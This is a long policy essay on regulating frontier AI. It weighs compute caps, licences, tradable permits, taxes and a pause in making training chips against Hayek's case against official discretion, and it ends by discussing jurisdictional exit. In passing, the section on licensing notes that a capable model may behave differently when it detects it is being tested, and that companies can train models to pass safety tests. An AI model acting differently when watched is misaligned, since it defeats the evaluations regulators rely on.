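Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The figure depends on the text and on how each model splits it into tokens, so it is less objective than it looks. Someone would have to choose a standard text and keep it out of every developer's training data.

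OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, but it gives no numerical cutoff for that or for perplexity. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment". Because the standards are still a proposal, not law, OpenAI doesn't settle who would interpret them.

The US government has already gone further toward pure command than any of these proposals. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations that left other developers with little idea of what would trigger another.

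### Whether every AI rule slides into command

Critics can argue that these differences won't last. Lawmakers can't measure danger directly, so they have to write rules about something they can measure, such as training compute. As technology changes how closely that measure tracks danger, someone has to keep redefining the measure, and that person gets the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

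Lawmakers have often chosen measures that failed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 1967 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviets then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit. They did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. Similarly, the US Congress wrote elaborate rules in 1992 for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become common. A court later found that the rules didn't cover an early MP3 player, because it copied music from a computer's hard drive.

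Training compute is likely to go out of date even faster as a criterion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June policy framework to regulate large developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. It also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

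Experts disagree about where to draw the line. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews two proposals that would let only a joint international laboratory train the largest models. Bilge would draw the line at $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil at $10^{24}$. Their aims are much the same, so the tenfold difference suggests that neither figure is based on knowledge of where the danger begins.

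AI rules will therefore need revising, but revising a rule isn't the same as issuing a command. When a legislature lowers the speed limit from 65 to 55, the new limit still applies to drivers in general, and they still know it beforehand. A rule that uses a poor measure can also be better than no rule. The Institute for Law & AI article gives the example of a 55-mile-per-hour limit, which forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. People can still follow it, and police can enforce it, far more consistently than an order to drive safely.

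Lawmakers could even write the revisions into the rule. If they expected the threefold trend to continue, they could divide the threshold by three every year, and no official would have to decide anything. The formula would fail whenever progress jumped. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The formula could cover routine changes, but officials would still have to respond to jumps like this one.

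A better argument for the slide from general rules into commands is that very few companies build frontier models. Hayek wanted laws to apply to people the lawmakers don't know. Millions of people drive, so nobody can change a speed limit to help or hurt one particular driver. If only five companies train models near a threshold, the officials who move it know whose next model they are stopping. The new threshold would be general on paper but would work much like a command. Publishing changes well in advance would help, because officials know less about which company will be near the threshold in two years, but it would also leave a bad threshold in force for longer.

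Very broad rules also turn into commands, because so many people break them that officials must choose whom to pursue. An American computer-crime law, read literally, made criminals of hundreds of millions of people who shared a password or used a work computer for personal business. Courts eventually narrowed it, and one warned that crimes so common and so rarely prosecuted invite arbitrary enforcement. A ban on research that advances toward superintelligence could have the same problem, since a great deal of ordinary computer science makes AI a little better.

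The Institute for Law & AI article recommends that lawmakers review rules often and state each rule's purpose in its text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the moratorium draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), does something similar. It lists particular chemicals for inspection but bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so a new nerve agent is illegal before anyone lists it. An AI treaty could likewise combine a compute threshold with a ban on deliberately evading it. Enforcing that ban would require judging intent, which courts have long experience doing.

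### What can confine an official's discretion

Supporters of regulation can reply that discretion is tolerable if the law limits it. Legislators can require an agency to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions on appeal, and they can set an expiry date for its powers. These measures would have helped in the June dispute, but each works only under certain conditions.

Published criteria limit officials' discretion only if an outsider can check whether a company has met them. A statute that lets an agency block any model posing an unacceptable risk leaves the agency to decide what counts as unacceptable. Companies can also exploit published criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea of mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic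 already wrote one safety document to satisfy a state law while keeping another as its real policy.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when the agency misses it. If the application is approved by default, an understaffed agency will license models it has never examined. If it is refused by default, officials can stop a company without giving a reason.

The safeguard that mattered most to Hayek was appeal to independent courts that could review the substance of an official's decision, including whether it followed from the law and the facts. A judge can do this if the law sets a maximum score for models on a specific test. If the law requires only that the regulator be satisfied, the judge can either defer to the regulator or substitute her own guess. International appeals would be harder still, because the MIRI treaty would put the two most powerful states in charge of its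 council, and it is difficult to imagine a court that could overrule them both.

Expiry dates can limit an authority or strengthen it, depending on what expires. If the authority's own power lapses after three years, its supporters have to make their case again. But a company whose permission lapses every week has to stay on good terms with whoever renews it. With Aguirre's metered chips, the power to renew permissions would itself need an expiry date, as a check on whoever held it.

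### One training run under a ban and under a licence

Suppose a company wants to train a model for hospitals with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose also that the law bans all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and has no other provisions. The company can work out in a minute that the law forbids its plan, and no official can exempt it or its largest rival.

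If this model was harmless, the ban would prohibit it needlessly. The ban would also not cover a much smaller model trained to design viruses. And the company could adapt by training a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and is legal. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run of that size in two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP today. The company could then legally build something better than the model it had to give up, and so could everyone else. Legislators would have to lower the threshold or accept that the ban had only delayed such models.

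Suppose instead that the law requires a licence, which a regulator grants when she is satisfied that the model is safe. She could approve the hospital model and refuse the one for designing viruses, so if she judged well, licensing would work better than the ban on both. But the company can't predict her decision. It may spend a year preparing evidence and then learn that a rival got a licence with less evidence.

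Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that a regulator could judge well, because he argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Decisions would therefore rest on "unprincipled judgements", and he expects regulators to approve dangerous models because there is so much pressure to keep building. Drug regulators face a different pressure, because the public blames them for a drug that kills people but rarely for a cure that arrives late. An AI regulator might likewise be too strict instead of too lenient. The direction of the error would depend on who held the job and who was applying pressure, which is partly why Hayek distrusted discretion.

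Legislators could narrow the licence by requiring the agency to publish tests, such as whether a model gives an amateur useful help with making a virus, and to answer applications within sixty days with written reasons. Any company whose model passed could claim a licence as a right. This would satisfy Hayek's condition for permits. But the tests, like a count of operations, would measure the danger only indirectly. They are a closer measure than the count but easier to defeat, since a company can train a model to pass them and a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Computing power is harder to disguise, at least while large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

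The choice between the two forms therefore depends mostly on how good the tests are. While the tests are poor, a licence adds the regulator's discretion without adding much knowledge, whereas companies can predict a crude ban and officials can't sell exemptions from it. If researchers learn to test models reliably, the ban's mistakes become harder to justify, and a licence that companies can claim as a right becomes the better rule.

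Neither form deals with a model that turns out to be dangerous in a way no published test covers. A law could let an agency halt such a model immediately for thirty days, after which the halt would end unless a court extended it. This would still be a command, but the company would know by when the agency had to justify it to a court.

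## What a cap on AI computing power has to know

A compute cap comes closer to a general rule than most AI proposals, but officials would still need to know how high to set it, who should get to use the computing power it permits, and when to change it. They can leave some of these decisions to other people, but not all.

### How high to set the cap

A government that wants less frontier training can limit it directly, or it can tax training compute and let developers decide how much to use. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know what it costs firms to comply. His comparison covers any regulated activity, including AI training.

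Let $q$ be the amount of training compute that developers give up. This costs them something and makes everyone else safer. The regulator aims for the amount $\hat q$ at which, as far as it can tell, the last unit given up costs developers exactly what it is worth to everyone else. Call that value $m$, and let $x = q - \hat q$ be any departure from the target. Near the target,

$$\text{marginal cost} = m + \alpha + C''x, \qquad \text{marginal benefit} = m + B''x.$$

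The slope of marginal cost, $C''$, is positive because developers give up their least valuable training first. The slope of marginal benefit, $B''$, is negative because the first cuts remove the most danger. Only developers know $\alpha$, the regulator's error about costs. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so a larger $\sigma^2$ means the regulator knows less about costs.

Under a cap, developers give up exactly $\hat q$, so $x = 0$ whatever their costs turn out to be. Under a tax of $m$ on each unit they use, they cut back until another cut would cost more than the tax it saves, which happens at $x = -\alpha/C''$. Compared with the cap, the tax changes the net benefit by

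$$-\alpha x + \tfrac{1}{2}(B'' - C'')x^2 = \frac{\alpha^2(C'' + B'')}{2C''^2}.$$

Since $\alpha^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the average advantage of the tax is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2(C'' + B'')}{2C''^2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ favours the tax and a negative one favours the cap. In Jensen and Vestergaard's (2003) restatement of the result, the choice depends on the sign of the sum of the two slopes. The regulator's ignorance of costs makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which instrument is better.

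Suppose $\sigma^2 = 2$ and $C'' = 1$. If $B'' = -4$, $\Delta = 2(1-4)/2 = -3$, so the cap is better. If $B'' = -0.5$, $\Delta = 2(1-0.5)/2 = +0.5$, so the tax is better. A tax lets developers use what they know about their own costs, but makes the total amount of training unpredictable. That unpredictability does more harm the more steeply danger rises.

Many people who want a cap think danger rises steeply past some point, perhaps once models can do AI research on their own. If officials knew roughly where that point was, $B''$ would be strongly negative around it and they should choose a cap. But suppose they know only that the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. Each extra unit of compute in that range then has the same chance of crossing it, so $B''$ is zero and $\Delta$ is $+1$ in the example. A steep rise in danger therefore isn't enough to justify a cap over a tax,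 at least for officials who judge by average losses. Officials who mostly wanted to avoid the worst case might still choose a cap, but they would have to set it near the bottom of the range and forbid a lot of training that was probably safe.

A better argument for a cap is that the formula assumes the regulator's errors about costs are uncorrelated with its errors about danger, and for AI they are probably correlated. If researchers find a method that makes compute more productive, giving up compute becomes more expensive, and the same compute also becomes more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would then train more when they ought to train less. If $\kappa$ is the covariance between the two errors, $\Delta$ falls by $\kappa/C''$. In the second example, $\kappa = 1$ would change $\Delta$ from $+0.5$ to $-0.5$.

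*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that Weitzman's argument for limits holds only if the government has to charge one fixed rate. A tax could instead start low and become prohibitive as training approached a dangerous amount of compute. Officials would then need to know only how harmful each amount of compute was, not developers' costs. This works well for a pollutant that scientists understand, but it doesn't help much with AI, because officials know least about the harm.

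*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the comparison to several governments that respond to one another's policies. If their uncertainties are independent, each government's best instrument still depends on the slopes of its own benefits and costs. A world authority that imposed a cap everywhere would therefore choose the wrong instrument for some countries. But a new training method would surprise every government at once, so their uncertainties about AI are hardly independent. A government that counts only its own benefits may also restrain its developers too little, whichever instrument it uses.

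Enforcement also limits where a cap can be set. *Is a pause enforceable?* asks whether every limit has a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer catch violators. If so, a cap below that point would mostly bind honest developers. But a cap just below the dangerous level would leave little time to react to cheating. *AI breakout time* points out that existing models already help researchers build their successors, so the more capable the permitted models are, the faster a violator could go from them to a dangerous one.

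A small cut in compute would also achieve less than it seems to. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, halving a developer's compute sets it back by only about seven and a half months.

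### Who may use the permitted compute

Under a cap on each training run, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone may train up to the limit. If the cap instead covers the total compute that all developers use for frontier training, there must be some way to decide who may use it. Officials could choose between projects, but they would need to know what every developer was planning and how much each project was worth.

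Permits let officials avoid this. Suppose a government auctions permits that each allow $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the price settles at \$10 million. A company building a medical model buys one because it expects to earn \$12 million from that much compute, while a company with a slightly better chatbot expects only \$8 million and doesn't buy. If the chatbot company already held a permit, it could sell the permit to the medical company and both would gain. Officials don't have to learn either figure. They set the total and, as Hayek would have wanted, leave its allocation to people with local knowledge.

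Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits of this kind, adjusted for risk. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in each period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a *risk multiplier*, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system.

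If one permit covers $10^{24}$ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 100 permits. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need only 50, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200. At \$10 million per permit, the careful developer pays \$1.5 billion less than the careless one, so developers have a strong reason to invest in safety. But the multipliers bring back much of the knowledge problem, since somebody has to decide that one company is four times as risky as another. They also make the total amount of computation less certain. A hundred permits would allow $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP if careful developers bought them all, but only $5 \times 10^{25}$ if careless ones did.

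Even accurate multipliers might not be enough. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can do better than tradable permits when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, even if the trading ratios reflect expected benefits. When the benefits of restricting each good are independent, tradable permits are never the best choice. Some dangers from AI may be independent. If a company whose models break into computers uses less compute, that doesn't make up for another company using more to build models that design viruses. With a single market, most of the permitted compute could go to biology in a year when biology was profitable. Separate limits would prevent this, but then officials would have to decide how much compute each field gets.

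Permits also go to the highest bidder, and how much a company bids depends on the private profit it expects. A company that expected to get far ahead of all its rivals by automating AI research would bid very high, even though its project might be the most dangerous. Giving permits away to existing companies would avoid the bidding but favour them over newcomers.

Christoph concedes that compute isn't the same thing as harm and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold. He relies on the precedent of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 with so many permits that their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and he reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. Subsidies for wind and solar account for some of that fall. The carbon regulators also had time to correct the oversupply, because a few extra years of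 emissions do only a little extra damage, but an AI regulator might not have that time.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of its compute that each company spends on making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. Each company would log every workload, with details such as the model, the data and the user, and someone would classify it as capabilities research or not. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their proposal targets the danger much more closely than a permit auction does, but it requires a central body to know what thousands of researchers are doing, which an auction does not.

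### When to move the cap

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite continues, a given amount of compute will do as much in five years as $3^5 = 243$ times that amount does today. A cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP would then allow a model that takes $2.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to train today.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over time. The last column of the table shows how long it would take until a model that now takes $10^{27}$ FLOP would take only $10^{24}$.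 If $10^{27}$ is dangerous and governments can't detect runs below $10^{24}$, a cap could work for only that long.

| Compute required halves every | Gain per year | Gain after five years | Time for $10^{27}$ FLOP to shrink to $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 20× | 11.6 years |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 180× | 6.6 years |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 243× | 6.3 years |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 4,100× | 4.2 years |

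These estimates describe years without a cap. A cap would probably slow progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement appears only in very large training runs. If so, a low cap would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. AI systems that do research could make it outdated faster. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), like the treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, which would keep the cap effective for longer.

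The ageing also matters more the longer the cap has to last. A cap meant to last one year could stay at the same level, but one meant to last ten would need repeated revision. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Compute spent after *pretraining* makes the cap harder to define. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers, and can let the finished model use more compute to reason before it replies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that nearly every major regulation assumes that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities. If reasoning becomes the main source instead, a count of pretraining operations will leave out the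 compute that produces those abilities.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and denies that frontier abilities require large pretraining runs. This looks overstated. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If 100,000 chips each averaged $10^{15}$ operations per second for five months, the total would be about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Fithian didn't say how much of this went to pretraining, but leading developers evidently still need a huge amount of training compute. A cap that counted every stage of training would cover it, but not the compute people use to run the finished model.

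That last part is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Regulators can miss this kind of capacity. US export controls, for example, restricted the chips China could use to train frontier models but left it able to buy Nvidia's H20, which runs models well, as ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* complained.

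Inspectors could check what a count of operations leaves out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors broad access to frontier laboratories, including their code, internal messages and computer usage. The inspectors could then check whether laboratories were complying with limits on later stages of training or a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves.

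If officials do keep the cap up to date, permits have an advantage over a tax. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, consider permits that firms can trade over time. Firms that expect a tighter limit next year will pay more for a permit now, so the current price reflects the policy they expect. In their model, a government that wants to maximise society's net benefits can use a series of updates to get the best possible outcome in every period. A fixed tax can't do this, because it doesn't change until the government changes it. But the result depends on firms expecting good updates. If they expected lobbyists to get the cap raised, the current price would reflect that instead.

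### What became of the legal thresholds

Governments have chosen such numbers as thresholds for extra duties, but not as caps. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace that figure with a better definition. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

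California's legislature passed a bill with the same figure, SB 1047, in 2024. Before passing it, legislators added a condition that the training compute had to cost more than \$100 million. They also extended the bill to modified versions of covered models if the modification took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost over \$10 million. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, record these changes and the governor's veto that September. A later California law, on transparency, took effect in 2026. It keeps the $10^{26}$ figure but counts later training of the same model as well as the original run, and it requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

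The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission must keep this test up to date with the technology, and can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The Commission seems not to have changed the threshold. If efficiency has tripled each year, training with $10^{25}$ FLOP now achieves what took about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ when the EU adopted the law. The threshold could therefore miss models that would have seemed alarming in 2024. It also covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, since GPT-4 already exceeded it.

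Politics changed these thresholds much more than evidence did. Trump's repeal and the veto in California had little to do with new findings about how much computing power makes AI dangerous, and new evidence does not seem to have changed any threshold that became law. The record is short, but it suggests that it is optimistic to expect regular scientific revisions of a global cap, since several governments would have to support each one.

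Pistillo and colleagues think a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Setting such a threshold too low does limited damage, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to fill in forms and run tests. A cap with the same error would keep anyone from using the model. Officials therefore need much better knowledge to set a cap than to set a reporting threshold.

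Some policy researchers would gather that knowledge first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. They want the US government to learn more about how far companies have automated AI research, and to improve its own ability to respond. If a slowdown became necessary, they would define what level of automation is dangerous and then encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest research. This is sensible if there is time to learn, but the information will arrive too late to use if the danger comes first.

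### A pause in making training chips

In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would avoid the need to choose a number for the cap. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but can't practically train new ones. The pause would last about ten years, and governments would register existing training chips and gradually retire them. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, describes the proposal as the work of 26 researchers, himself included.

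One kind of inference-only chip has a single model built into its circuits. Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy in August, makes such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), but running a substantially different model requires manufacturing a new chip. This drawback is serious while companies release new models every few months, but it would matter much less during a pause.

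The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips use, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, add that ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* cautions that ASML has competitors, which could surpass its technology.

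Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI has no physical choke points like those of nuclear weapons. He says outsiders can't tell whether a company is using rented machines to train a model with 70 billion parameters or to forecast the weather. That may be true of a run that size. But the pause is aimed at frontier training, which uses more than 100,000 chips for months and is much harder to pass off as weather forecasting. If training becomes efficient enough, though, developers will be able to hide dangerous models as easily as Koonin thinks they already can.

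For now, control over a few suppliers reduces the knowledge that a global authority needs. Inspectors could count machines at a handful of factories and follow the paperwork for expensive equipment. A central office can collect that kind of knowledge without predicting how much compute will be dangerous in 2031. Krueger reports that the group's analysis suggests governments could find more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, but the remainder could still matter. If the world had 20 million such chips, 0.1 percent would be 20,000, about a fifth of the number Fithian gives for Astra. With efficiency tripling every year, those 20,000 could do the same job as Astra's chips after about a year and a half, if one organisation collected them all. The Berkeley authors accept the general point, writing in the English version of their article, published by Mint, that a pause could last a decade or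 more depending on how fast training efficiency improves.

Other decisions would be about chips instead of the cap. Officials would have to define which chips count as able to train, and the answer isn't obvious for chips more flexible than Taalas's. One suggestion is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can connect enough of them for frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so a limit that worked today might fail later.

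Somebody would also have to choose the models that inference-only chips may run. If a model is built into the circuit, a bad choice lasts as long as the hardware, and people who would have preferred a different model can't switch to it. Unlike a simple limit on training runs, making this choice would give a world body power over which AI people can use. The Berkeley paper also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where approved researchers could still use training chips, and officials would have to decide which researchers to approve.

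Governments could have more options if they checked how developers use ordinary chips. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes between verifying that chips only run permitted models and verifying that training stays within agreed limits. The second kind of check is arguably harder to build, but it would let some training continue. If governments can only verify that no training is happening, they have to forbid harmless training along with dangerous training.

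## Exit as a check on governments

A worldwide halt to making training chips would leave a company nowhere to build a frontier model, even if its own government were friendly. How much this loss of exit matters depends on how much the threat of leaving restrains governments and on who can leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who dislikes a product can stop buying it, which is exit, or complain, which is voice. Residents can likewise move away, or vote, protest and lobby. A threat to leave makes a complaint more effective, but people who have left usually stop complaining, and exit only works if departures hurt the organisation. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to the roads, and the railways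 could rely on public money to cover their losses.

### Choosing a town

Many people can enjoy a public service such as a park at once, so each of them has a reason to understate how much they want it and hope that others will pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, used a model with seven assumptions to argue that moving house solves this problem for local services. A family that chooses a town with good schools and high taxes over a cheaper one reveals what it wants, much as a shopper does.

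1. People can move freely, and they go wherever the services and taxes suit them best.
2. They know how towns differ.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job.
5. No town's services help or harm people in other towns.
6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident.
7. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose some.

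Under these assumptions, people sort themselves into towns that offer roughly what they want. If lifeguards won higher pay, for example, taxes in beach towns would rise, and residents who didn't care about the beach might move inland. They would move only if the tax savings exceeded the cost of moving, so the match between people and towns gets worse as moving gets more expensive.

The fifth assumption, which excludes spillovers, matters most for a dangerous technology. Tiebout knew it was unrealistic. He noted that a town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour's policing is inadequate. He thought some form of integration might be justified if such effects were large enough, and gave the FBI as an example. So the paper that economists usually cite in favour of competition between governments also contains an argument for central authority.

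Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, found that Tiebout's model doesn't generalise well. He built a rigorous version that gives efficient results, but its assumptions make public services essentially private goods. When he relaxed those assumptions, he found examples in which people and towns never reach a stable arrangement, or reach one that wastes resources.

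### Governments that would take more if they could

Tiebout was mostly interested in matching people to services. The argument that mobility restrains bad governments is different, and it doesn't need his whole model. Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax*, assume the worst about governments. A government collects revenue $R$, spends a fixed share $a$ of it on public services and keeps the rest,

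$$S = (1-a)R.$$

If moving costs nothing and nobody prefers one place to another, a government that keeps anything for itself will lose its taxpayers to a cheaper rival. This drives $S$ to zero, even though every government is greedy.

This changes when some places are better than others. Suppose a firm earns \$100 million a year in its current country and could earn \$90 million in the next best one, and moving would cost the equivalent of \$5 million a year. The firm will then stay unless its government takes over \$15 million a year more than the other government would. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that people who live near sunny beaches or oil are easier to exploit than people in dull places. They therefore expect people to want constitutional limits on taxation even if everyone could move freely.

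Brennan and Buchanan also fill a gap in the standard economics of federalism, which holds that a government should be large enough to include everyone its policy affects but gives no reason against making it larger. Their reason is that a larger jurisdiction is harder to leave. When a danger crosses every border, the need to include everyone affected favours a global authority, but the difficulty of leaving counts against one, so someone has to judge which matters more.

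Investors need a state that can credibly promise not to confiscate their wealth. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) argues that federalism helped England and the United States make that promise. A Hoover Institution article on Russia lists four conditions for "market-preserving federalism". Regional governments must have the main authority over their economies, share a common market, bear their own financial losses, and have powers that the centre can't remove at will. Under these conditions, a region that adopts costly rules to please a lobby puts its own firms at a disadvantage against firms in neighbouring regions.

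The article notes that the Dutch Republic, England and the United States were each the world's richest nation in their time, and it counts all three as federal, though England only de facto. India, Argentina and Brazil are also federal and did much worse, which the article attributes to missing conditions. That may be right, but a few countries can't establish it when the people classifying them already knew which had become rich.

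The common market also needs an authority to stop regions from closing their borders to one another. In a federation this is the central government, and no region can opt out of its rule. Some exit therefore depends on a higher body that people can't easily escape. Somin concedes in his Cato Institute essay that a world government could break down barriers to migration, letting people choose more freely among the policies that countries still controlled. But he doubts that it would, since many governments tolerate or enforce barriers to movement inside their own borders.

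Somin's main argument is that the United States, Canada and Australia have taken in millions of people who fled corrupt or oppressive governments, and that people fleeing a world government would have nowhere to go. This is a strong argument against a world state. But exit already gives most people little protection, because another country has to let them in. The United Nations estimated that about 304 million people, less than 4 percent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Many others are happy where they are, and governments may behave better because people could leave, but poor people without visas can't make that threat.

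### The race to the bottom that researchers didn't find

Governments that fear losing firms might drop useful rules as well as bad ones. Economists call this a *race to the bottom*. In a 2004 review of research on environmental standards, *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, Holzinger and Knill reported little support for this idea. Some case studies found the opposite. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, for example, most other US states soon followed.

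Researchers have offered several explanations. Complying with environmental rules may be too small a share of firms' costs to justify moving. Governments can sometimes keep out foreign goods that don't meet their standards. Holzinger and Knill add that competing governments also cooperate, especially in the European Union, where common rules can prevent a race to the bottom.

Researchers also distinguish *product standards* from *process standards*. A product standard covers whatever is sold in a country, so a firm can't avoid it by moving its factory. A process standard covers how firms make things. If a country requires filters on its power plants, its steel becomes more expensive, and its steelmakers may lose business to countries without the filters. Researchers therefore expect more downward pressure on process standards. In AI, a test that every model must pass before sale is a product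 standard, while a limit on training is a process standard. By moving abroad, companies could therefore undermine a national training limit much more easily than a national sales rule.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner doubts that competition between jurisdictions has changed regulation much. Cato Unbound's *The “Thickening” of Global Government* summarises his view that globalisation has led neither to a race to the bottom nor to liberation from the state. He thinks great powers can shift standards worldwide when they agree, but tend not to agree when changing their own rules would be too burdensome.

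If firms rarely move because of regulation, as these findings suggest, supporters of strict rules have less reason to fear lax countries, but opponents also have less reason to think exit restrains governments. Exit might still restrain taxes, which can cost a firm far more than a filter does. Cooperation may also be hiding pressures that would appear without it. But someone who thinks the threat of exit prevents bad rules needs to explain why it would not also prevent good ones.

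### Choosing a regulator without moving

Some firms can change regulators without moving, because agencies' powers overlap. In the 1980s, a gas company in Southern California and its customers asked for federal instead of state regulation of a new pipeline, which meant less trouble and lower prices. Tarko and Farrant (2019), in *The efficiency of regulatory arbitrage*, mention this case but doubt that such choices generally produce efficient rules. Firms are better than households at comparing regulators, but they are also much better at lobbying them.

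In Tarko and Farrant's model, a regulator grants a favour, such as a licence, to $N$ firms. A monopoly would be worth $\rho$, so each firm's share is $r = \rho/N$. If $\psi$ is the chance that the favour holds up, each firm will spend up to $\psi r$ to get it. Enforcement costs the regulator $c$ per firm, so the regulator gains

$$\pi = \psi r N - cN = \psi\rho - cN.$$

If all regulators act together and none can deviate, $\psi$ doesn't depend on $N$. The regulators then do best with $N = 1$, and a single firm gets a monopoly.

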